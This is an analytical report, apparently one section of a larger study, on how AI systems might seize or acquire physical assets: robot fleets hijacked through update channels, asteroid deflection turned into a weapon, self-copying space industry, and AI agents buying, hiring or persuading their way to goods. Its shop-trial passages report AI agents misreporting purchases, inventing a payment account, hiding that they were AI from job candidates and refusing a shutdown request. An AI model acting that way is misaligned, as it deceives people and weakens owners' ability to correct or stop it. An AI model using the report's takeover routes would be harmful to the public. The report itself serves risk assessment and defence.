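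Explosives are a larger obstacle. A hijacked delivery robot carries parcels, so somebody would have to obtain explosives and load them, probably at many places without attracting attention. A state can do this. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small armed drones that it had smuggled near them in lorries. The operation shows that cheap drones can destroy valuable targets, but Ukraine's security service spent about 18 months preparing it and supplied all the drones and explosives itself. An AI system with only a network connection would need people to do that work.

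Battery life limits a campaign more than a single attack. Small drones typically fly for about half an hour, and Unitree advertises about two hours for its G1 humanoid. Either could be enough for one short trip. An insurgency like the one in RAND's table would need chargers, replacement batteries and repairs, and the owners could cut power to the chargers.

A flat battery can help an attacker who wants to block roads. The car can no longer drive to a new target, but it blocks the road until someone moves it. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

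The assumption about connectivity matters most for the worst case. The most capable general models run in data centres, so a robot that relies on one for its plans gets no new ones when the connection fails. A robotaxi has enough computing power on board to drive, but it doesn't carry a general model that could plan an attack. RAND's most dangerous robot could carry such a model and keep planning without a connection. No fleet of robots with that ability is in use today.

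Future software could change this faster than new hardware could. GPT-6 Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.5 on simulated robot-arm tasks needed no change to the arms. An update could likewise make machines already in homes and factories more capable, which is the best argument for RAND's warning. But an update cannot add hands to a vacuum cleaner or a larger battery to a small drone, and a robot can run a large model on board only if it has enough computing power.

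### The first hour and the days after

An attack through the update channel could do its worst harm within minutes. In 2016, a man killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd in Nice, France. If an intruder could disable collision avoidance in hundreds of moving cars, many people might die before the operator understood what was happening. No one has done this to a robotaxi fleet in any published incident. The intruder would need working malicious driving software and a way past the company's signing and testing, whereas a failed server might be enough to cause a traffic jam.

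The operator's first defence would be to order the cars to pull over, as Waymo did in San Francisco. If the intruder had locked the operator out of its servers, the phone company could cut the cars' connection. The mobile carrier Sprint did something similar in 2015, after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over its network with the driver's consent. Sprint blocked the route they had used, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to repair the flaw.

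Cutting the connection would prevent new commands, but if the cars stop wherever they lose contact, they could block the roads just as an attack would. Malicious software already installed in a car could also keep running. Police can drive some robotaxis by hand, and Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but disabled cars need towing. If a city had 20 tow trucks free and each removal took 45 minutes, clearing 100 cars would take almost four hours, and clearing 800 would take 30 hours.

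The fleet would stay out of service after the roads had reopened. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some airlines took days to recover. A robotaxi company would face similar work after a malicious update, and it would also have to convince the authorities that the intruder was gone.

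That can take months. After the Wuhan failure, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and suspended Baidu's service in the city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. In early July, residents began posting videos of the cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers.

Wuhan still had human taxi drivers during those three months. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a society that had given robots much of its repair work might lack trained people when it needed to switch the robots off. An attacker could then cause lasting damage even after losing control of every machine, because the owners would have to either run a fleet they did not trust or leave the work undone.

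## Could mining machines and spacecraft beyond Earth be turned to harm?

Nobody has yet mined anything beyond Earth for profit. In late 2026, the machines there that an AI system could misuse are a few rovers, landers and probes, and thousands of satellites orbiting Earth. Most of the worry is about two later possibilities. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and a mining industry that built its own machines might grow too large for any government to stop.

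### What exists in late 2026

Government missions have brought back all the material that people have collected from the Moon and the asteroids:

| Mission | Source | Year of return | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (six landings) | Moon | 1969–1972 | 382 kg |
| Luna 16, 20 and 24 (Soviet probes) | Moon | 1970–1976 | About 0.3 kg |
| Hayabusa | Asteroid Itokawa | 2010 | Under 1 mg |
| Chang'e 5 | Moon | 2020 | 1.73 kg |
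| Hayabusa2 | Asteroid Ryugu | 2020 | 5.4 g |
| OSIRIS-REx | Asteroid Bennu | 2023 | 121.6 g |
| Chang'e 6 | Far side of the Moon | 2024 | 1.94 kg |

The three asteroid missions together returned about 127 grams, roughly the weight of a small apple.

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids for metals such as platinum, has flown two missions, and neither did its main job. The first, Brokkr-1, went into Earth orbit in April 2023 with a small refinery. Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission* reports that the company took 20 days to get a signal from it, because the rocket had released more than 50 other satellites at the same time. Wall's *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (2026) reports that AstroForge never managed to activate the refinery. In February 2025 the company launched Odin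 to fly past an asteroid, but had trouble communicating with it and lost it. The next mission, DeepSpace-2, should meet an asteroid. It will share a rocket with a Moon lander that Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) lists for early 2027.

Interlune, a Seattle company, wants to extract helium-3 from Moon soil. This rare gas is useful for detecting nuclear material and cooling quantum computers. Interlune (2026) claims nearly $500 million in binding purchase agreements and has built a full-scale prototype of its excavator. In August, Interlune announced a test on Earth in which it put ordinary helium into a lunar mineral and extracted it by heating. Its first Moon mission will only map minerals. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Interlune снова привлекла $5 млн на добычу гелия-3 на Луне*, expected that mission to leave at the end of the year.

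An intruder who took control of an excavator on the Moon could wreck it or a nearby lander, but nobody lives there to be hurt. That would change if NASA builds its planned base near the south pole, where an excavator might work close to a pressurised cabin.

Satellites in Earth orbit could do more damage sooner. In 2009, a dead Russian satellite accidentally hit a working American one, leaving about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. SpaceX's Starlink network has roughly 10,000 satellites that share software, and in July 2025 a software failure cut off its users worldwide for about two and a half hours. A malicious update could in principle make many of them collide. People would lose communications, and other satellites would have to dodge the debris. Starlink satellites fly low enough that the thin upper air would drag most debris down within a few years.

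### How people command a spacecraft

Operators on the ground write a list of timed commands, test it in a simulator and transmit it through a large dish antenna. The spacecraft's computer checks the commands, stores them and carries them out. Better-protected craft also check a code that proves who sent the commands. The spacecraft then reports its condition by radio. If it detects a serious fault, it usually enters a safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions.

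To command a spacecraft, an AI system with only a network connection would have to break into a control centre or hire time on somebody else's antenna. In 2008, an intruder twice interfered with Terra, a NASA satellite that observes the Earth. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in 2011 that the intruder had completed every step needed to command the satellite but had sent no commands. An attack can also affect only equipment on the ground. In February 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network without damaging the satellite.

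A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a person on Earth can drive a slow machine there. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). An operator who saw a rover heading for a cliff would be seeing what happened several minutes earlier, and the order to stop would take just as long to arrive. The craft therefore has to make urgent decisions itself.

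NASA's Perseverance rover has gradually taken over more of its own driving and scheduling, using two programs that are not general-purpose models. One, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between fixed points on a planned route. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the rover now covers almost all its routes without direct human intervention. Since October 2023, the other program has adjusted the rover's schedule to current conditions and to how long each task really takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

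### Claude's two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) let Claude, a general-purpose AI model, plan routes for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover followed Claude's waypoints for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first drives on another world planned by AI.

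The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude examined orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then criticised and revised the route and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Engineers and conventional software checked Claude's plan before it was sent to Mars. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, these showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers changed the route there. Their other changes were also minor. On Mars, the rover's AutoNav system could still steer around rocks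 missed during planning.

Two successful drives show that Claude can plan a short route when experts prepare the data and check the work, but not how often it would plan a bad one. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve planning time. Neither account compares Claude's routes with routes people drew for the same ground.

The order of the checks matters more than their number. Perseverance's second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the rover would travel about 66 metres between a mistake and the arrival of a correction. People therefore have to do all their checking before transmission. A delay of hours does no harm at that stage, so a rover is much easier to supervise than a robotaxi.

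AstroForge plans to give up that advantage. Its AI model, Solo, will first fly on DeepSpace-2 in "shadow mode", making decisions that the spacecraft ignores. On a later mission, Autonomy-1, Solo will coordinate the craft in Earth orbit, on top of conventional flight software. Wall reports that the company intends to send no commands after the craft separates from its rocket, though the craft will send back data so that staff can see what Solo decides. If the company keeps to this plan, an intruder in the control centre will have no routine commands to falsify, but staff will also not intervene if they see Solo make a mistake. The risk is modest for a small craft in Earth orbit, but AstroForge wants the same software to run a fleet of mining craft in deep space because controlling many probes by hand would be expensive.

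### The deflection dilemma

In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that any reliable way to turn asteroids away from Earth could also turn them towards it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a country with the technology would rarely need it for defence but would often have an asteroid it could use in an attack.

An impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens naturally perhaps once in several hundred thousand years, so the chance in any one century is far below 1%. Sagan and Ostro argued that even a slight chance of a government or a madman misusing deflection technology could therefore outweigh the protection it gives. They wanted astronomers to survey the sky first, and governments to build deflection systems only after somebody found a real threat.

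The usual reply is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon because it takes years to arrive, astronomers can watch it coming, and a state that wants to destroy a city already has missiles that arrive in half an hour. These are good reasons for a state to prefer missiles, but they matter less to an attacker who has no missiles or doesn't mind destroying everybody, the kind of attacker Sagan and Ostro feared. An AI system might keep to a plan for that long, but it would have to keep control of its spacecraft for years while AI companies replaced their models every few months.

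In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a self-inflicted asteroid impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. He includes accidents, such as a miner losing control of an asteroid while moving it. Plans for moving asteroids have so far involved small ones. A 2012 study for the Keck Institute for Space Studies proposed bringing a rock about 7 metres across, weighing about 500 tonnes, into orbit around the Moon. If a rock of that size fell towards Earth, it would probably break up in the atmosphere.

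The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart pointed out that even a well-intentioned deflection mission could endanger a country that was not originally at risk. If the mission doesn't push the asteroid far enough to miss the Earth, the predicted impact point moves across the Earth's surface and may stop on that country. Governments would have to agree on the direction of the push before they knew it would work.

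### What DART did to Dimorphos

Sagan and Ostro wrote before anyone had moved an asteroid. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft, weighing about 580 kg, hit Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second. Dimorphos is an asteroid roughly 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. DART steered itself for the last four hours because Dimorphos was too small and too distant for people to guide the craft from Earth.

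Before the DART spacecraft hit it, the asteroid Dimorphos took 11 hours 55 minutes to circle Didymos. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, found that the impact shortened this time by 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the impact changed the asteroid's speed along its orbit by about 2.7 millimetres per second.

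Most of the push came from the recoil of rock that the collision threw off the surface. This made the total change in momentum (mass multiplied by velocity) about 3.6 times the momentum DART itself brought. The exact factor depends on the density of Dimorphos, which nobody has measured well, so Cheng and colleagues gave a range from 2.2 to 4.9. The European probe Hera should narrow that range by measuring the asteroid's mass. *Moon landings, asteroid missions and new telescopes* (2026) listed Hera's arrival among the year's events.

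### Aiming a 100-metre asteroid at Earth

A rough calculation shows how far DART was from being a weapon. An asteroid 100 metres across with twice the density of water has a mass of about 1.05 billion kg. In this example, the attacker acts ten years, or about 316 million seconds, before the planned impact.

A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes the size of its orbit and therefore the time it takes to go round the Sun. On a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by a small fraction lengthens each lap by three times that fraction, so the asteroid arrives later on every lap. The drift after a time t is roughly:

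drift ≈ 3 × speed change × t

Moving the asteroid by one Earth radius, 6,370 km, requires a speed change of 6,370,000 ÷ (3 × 316,000,000), or about 7 millimetres per second. An asteroid chosen for an attack would normally start much further away, at around 0.05 astronomical units, or about 7.5 million km. An asteroid's orbit must come within that same distance of the Earth's for astronomers to class it as potentially hazardous. Closing that gap requires a speed change of about 8 metres per second.

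A 500 kg craft that hits at 6 km per second carries 3 million kg·m/s of momentum. The attacker needs to change the velocity of a 1.05 billion kg object by 8 m/s, which takes 8.4 billion kg·m/s, or 2,800 times as much.

| Gap to close in ten years | Speed change | Craft needed, no recoil | Craft needed with DART's factor of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Earth radius | 7 mm/s | 3 | 1 |
| 10 Earth radii | 7 cm/s | 25 | 7 |
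| 0.05 astronomical units | 8 m/s | 2,800 | 780 |

At DART's price of about $325 million, 780 craft would cost some $250 billion. Mass production would lower the price, but someone would still have to launch them all, and that many collisions might break up the asteroid. Only dozens of deep-space craft are flying in 2026, and most have little fuel left to change course, so an AI system that seized them all would still have far fewer than it needed.

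Aiming the asteroid would be just as hard. Earth's radius is less than a thousandth of the gap, so the total push would have to be right to within about 0.1%. If the push were 5% too strong, the asteroid would miss by nearly 60 Earth radii, about the distance to the Moon. The attacker would have to measure the asteroid's new path and send more craft to correct it.

The assumptions mostly favour the attacker. The formula works only if the gap lies along the asteroid's path, so that the asteroid arrives too early or too late. If the two orbits do not cross, the attacker also has to push the asteroid sideways, and a sideways drift does not build up the way a drift along the path does.

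An asteroid that was already going to pass close to the Earth would be much easier to use. Seven craft might be enough to close a gap of ten Earth radii. But such passes are rare. If a 100-metre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 10,000 years, one will pass within ten Earth radii roughly once in 150 years. The attacker would also have to know about the pass a decade ahead. An attacker could also exploit a keyhole, a small region of space near a planet where the planet's gravity bends an asteroid's path onto a later collision course. A tiny push can be enough to send an asteroid through a keyhole, but the aim has to be even more exact.

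Hitting Earth at 17 km per second, this asteroid would release about as much energy as 36 million tonnes of TNT, somewhat less than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It could destroy a big city and much of the surrounding region, but it would not end civilisation. For worldwide effects, the attacker would need an asteroid about a kilometre across, with 1,000 times the mass. Without recoil, closing the same gap with the larger asteroid would take 2.8 million of the craft.

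Deflecting the asteroid is easier than aiming it at Earth, if astronomers notice in time. With ten years left, moving it off a collision course means changing its speed by about 7 millimetres per second, around a thousandth of the change the attacker had to make. With one year left, the change needed is ten times as large, and there might be no time to build and launch anything. Early detection is therefore the best protection against both natural and deliberate impacts. Astronomers have found most near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. They would be more likely to notice hundreds of launches towards the same asteroid.

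### A space industry that copies itself

All these numbers apply only if every craft comes from Earth. An industry in space that built its own machines could make 780 craft without any launches from the ground.

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought together engineers and academics to study the idea. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon. Its robots would dig up soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a second factory within a year. If every factory copied itself each year, the total mass after n years would be:

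M = 100 tonnes × 2ⁿ

After ten years that is about 102,000 tonnes.

The hard part is closure, the study's term for the share of its own parts that a factory can make. The study considered a closure of 90 to 96% more practical than 100%, with Earth supplying parts that are light but hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings. The growth would stop if anyone cut off the supply of chips. At 96%, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth, and growing to 102,000 tonnes takes about 4,000 tonnes. Griffin-1, the next lander due under NASA's Moon programme, will carry a little over 455 kg of cargo, according to Jspace News, so supplying that growth would take nearly 9,000 such landings.

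*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes a much smaller start. People first operate simple machines on the Moon from Earth. Each generation of machines makes a larger share of the next one, until the industry needs nothing from Earth and runs by itself. In their model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment, or about 26 Griffin-1 loads, and produces 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes from Earth and faster manufacturing, it produces as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots.

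The gap between these two results shows how much depends on the assumed manufacturing speed. If we assume all the landed mass was present from the start, growing from 12 tonnes to 156 in 20 years implies a doubling time of about 5.4 years, while growing from 41 tonnes to 40,000 implies about 2 years. Metzger and colleagues calculate that a few more decades of growth could give the industry millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States, but they acknowledge that the model is simple and needs further analysis.

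Neither study had a working example, and there is still none. Nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts from raw soil, even on Earth, where there is breathable air and repair shops are nearby. A self-copying factory also needs robots that can do fine assembly for years without human help. GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug in 2026. Interlune makes its simulated Moon soil in quantities of grams to kilograms. Better software could solve the assembly problem fairly quickly, but it could not by itself supply a chip factory, which on Earth depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Similar growth on Earth would start with far more machines and no rockets to pay for.

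Until the industry reaches full closure, a government can stop it by blocking launches, withholding chips or refusing to buy the product. If it ever does reach full closure, the government would have to send commands that the machines still obeyed, or spacecraft to destroy them. An industry of 40,000 tonnes could then build 390 tonnes of impactors, the mass of 780 craft, from 1% of its machinery. It is safest to decide who can switch such machines off before they can make their own computers.

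### Who answers for a private spacecraft?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. The treaty does not distinguish between human and software decisions, so a state would still be responsible if an AI system had made the decision.

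The Liability Convention of 1972 covers compensation. A state that launches an object, or whose territory it is launched from, must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The convention was written for spacecraft, and it's unclear whether an asteroid that a company had pushed would count as a "space object".

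National licensing has more gaps than the treaty suggests. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries and reviews what is on board, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio communications. AstroForge announced in October 2024 that the FCC had approved the first commercial licence for deep-space radio. But American law has long given no agency clear authority over what a company does at an asteroid. A 2015 law lets American companies own the resources they extract, but it did not set up a full system for supervising the mining. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise such new activities.

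A company can also look for a more lenient regulator. In January 2018, the American company Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The FCC fined Swarm $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit. An AI system working through a front company could try the same thing, and a fine imposed after launch would not stop a craft already on its way to an asteroid.

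The treaty also does not define continuous supervision. A regulator could watch the data from a mission like Autonomy-1 but be unable to intervene if the company had not built in a way to command the craft. A licence could require an independent receiver that lets people on the ground shut off the engines, and public notice before any craft changes an asteroid's orbit, but the treaty does not specifically require either.

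## Could an AI system buy, hire or persuade its way to physical assets, and what would stop it?

An AI system could get a lot of physical work done by hiring companies, without breaking into anything. A crane company's staff ask how heavy a load is and who will pay, but rarely why the customer wants it moved. To collect transformers from a quay, the system could book a crane, a trailer and a driver by email, and each firm would see an ordinary job.

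The system would still need money and a name to put on contracts. In the best-documented tests so far, a company supplied both, and the AI systems spent the money fairly badly.

### Who owns what an AI system buys?

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot own a ship, be a party to a contract or employ anyone. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but no law followed. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

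An AI system can still buy things for a legal person, such as a company. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law under which two computer programs can form a binding contract, even if nobody reviewed the terms. The company that uses the program is then the buyer and has to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about refunds. Such rules give companies a reason to limit what their AI systems can order, but they don't stop an order from going through.

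What the law requires depends on how the system gets the asset:

- **Money** needs an account, and a bank should open one only for a person or company it has identified. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because anyone who holds the secret key can move the funds. An AI system could control a digital wallet that it does not legally own.
- **A lease, charter or purchase** needs a person or company that the other side can sue.
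- **Hired labour** needs a legal employer or client who owes the pay and, for employees, usually taxes and a minimum wage.
- **Persuasion** needs no permission if it is honest. Lying to obtain goods is fraud, but the police can charge only a person or company, and they may not find one behind the lie.

An AI system could in theory act legally through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law allows a company's founding agreement to bind the company to decisions made by software, and that all its human members could then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A simpler method is to find a person willing to act as a front, signing the papers and following the system's instructions.

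### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month and used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Its email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

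Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual goods and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss and did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Staff talked it into giving discounts, and after agreeing to end them, it brought them back within days.

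The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a web browser and proper records of customers and costs, and the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so Claudius had to go through a person before each purchase. Project Vend is therefore good evidence that an AI system can source goods and set prices, but weak evidence of what it would do with its own bank account.

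Anthropic also tried an AI supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A second approval from a copy of the same system adds little protection, because an argument that fools one will probably fool the other. The problem would be much more serious if AI systems ran factories and investment firms and did most of the monitoring of one another, which is the future that Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, considers most likely to end in catastrophe.

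Neither agent noticed when a deal was illegal. Both were ready to agree a price for onions to be bought months later, which a 1958 American law forbids. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Colleagues pointed out both problems, and the agents backed down. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

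An agent this easy to fool would be bad at gathering resources for itself. But a criminal could fool it too, and a company's purchasing agent may have a much larger budget than one that stocks an office fridge.

### A shop with a lease and staff

Andon Labs next opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. Its manager was an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company also obtained the permits.

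*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Luna used the money to hire painters. It found them through a review site, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for credit and interviewed job candidates, though it did not always tell them that it was an AI. When one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face.

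*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's own name 13 days after the shop opened, claims that the agent had also made consignment deals with local artists, in which the shop pays for goods only after selling them. If the post is accurate, an AI system obtained physical goods without paying up front, though the artists would still have had a claim against the company.

The shop has done badly as a business. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, and that its mistakes with the staff rota closed the shop for several days. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and Slashdot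 reports that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

In August, Andon Market dismissed a worker for the first time, after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the worker. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI system alone.

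It's hard to tell how much Luna decides. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes businesses with no human decision-makers, but an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot concluded that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A shop assistant said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. Unlike a valve, an employee can ignore an instruction, so an AI system that acts through employees has to give orders that make sense to them.

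Other tests by Andon Labs had better results. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's agent for a café in Sweden advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, and that the café passed a labour inspection. About 25 journalists at Fortune then tried to make Vendo, an agent that buys supplies, fail. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and finally ordered everything the night before the event.

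Vendo also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and return control to a person. The refusal may have been correct, since a customer has no authority to close a business. Still, an owner should be able to freeze the agent's bank account without the agent's cooperation.

No published account suggests that Claudius or Luna gathered money for anything except its shop. Anthropic warned after the first phase that more capable systems may eventually have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, which is consistent with the argument about instrumental goals. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone and banking tools to run other people's businesses, so more evidence should be available soon.

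### Hiring strangers for $25

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people. The site holds the payment until the worker finishes. Within two weeks, it reported 539,000 registered workers.

On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 adverts then visible to the public. The median pay was $25 per worker. Of these adverts, 99 had come through channels meant for software rather than through the ordinary web page. People can use those channels too, so AI systems may not have written all 99. The count would also miss any software that operates the web page like a person. Workers had no way to know whether an advert came from software, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including all 99 that used the software channels.

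Some of the adverts were plainly abusive, offering money for fake accounts, impersonation or help getting past a login check. Twelve of these were for gathering information or verifying something, at a median pay of $10. More than 90% of the jobs allowed remote work, so the sample contains few examples of an AI system paying for physical work. One account, apparently run by an agent, advertised an urgent delivery.

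The site's adverts offered 12,049 places and drew more than 50,000 applications, but Mehta and Deshkumar's counts imply that only 295 places were ever filled. One of the researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or any payment. An AI system could not yet rely on such a service to get a driver to a quay on time.

A harmful job can also look harmless. One worker might photograph the quay, another rent a trailer and a third sign for a delivery, without any of them knowing about the others. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the adverts with only one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading the same adverts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A rule that examines one advert at a time would also miss a job split among several workers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*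 (2026) argues that filters on these marketplaces must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. It also cautions that other researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman study on other sites before anyone can say how common the abuse is.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

Money isn't always necessary, because people also give things away when persuaded. In June 2026, researchers mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford published the largest test so far of AI systems against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

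In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics in advance, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

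The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by about one point, which could be chance. The debaters had typically taken 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. Holding an AI system to roughly human speed and length made a much bigger difference than the practice had, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply quickly.

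In the last experiment, which is the most relevant to resources, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But giving to a famous charity breaks no rules, whereas a port clerk who releases a transformer without the right papers could lose their job. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test requests of that kind. In AISI's own hacking tests, an agent with several false identities failed to persuade one software maintainer.

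Impersonation can work where argument would not, because an order seems to come from someone with the authority to give it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to fake all of the colleagues taking part. A second signature could have stopped the payment if the signer had not been on the call and had checked the order through a known phone number. The persuasion study suggests that the signer should also decide from the documents, without discussing the payment with the AI system requesting it.

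### Limits on money, ownership and licences

Companies and governments created most of the limits that apply to an AI buyer before AI existed, to prevent theft, fraud, money laundering and accidents.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Strain from a human front | Strain from many small purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Bank or card company, on the owner's instructions | The front opens another account with no cap | Caps on separate agents add up |
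| Approved payees | The owner's finance staff and bank | The front becomes a supplier and buys other things | An approved online marketplace sells almost anything |
| Second human signature | The owner's staff | The front may be one of the signers | Orders stay below the threshold, or the signer stops reading |
| Identity checks on customers | Banks and sellers, under financial regulators | A real person with real papers passes | Small accounts may get lighter checks |
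| Register of beneficial owners | Government company registries | The front claims to be the owner | Many small companies each look harmless |
| Licences | Shipping, explosives and launch authorities | The front applies | Some goods need no licence in small amounts |

Spending caps and lists of approved payees are the strongest protection against an AI system that works inside a company. The bank applies them automatically, so the system can't get around them by persuasion.

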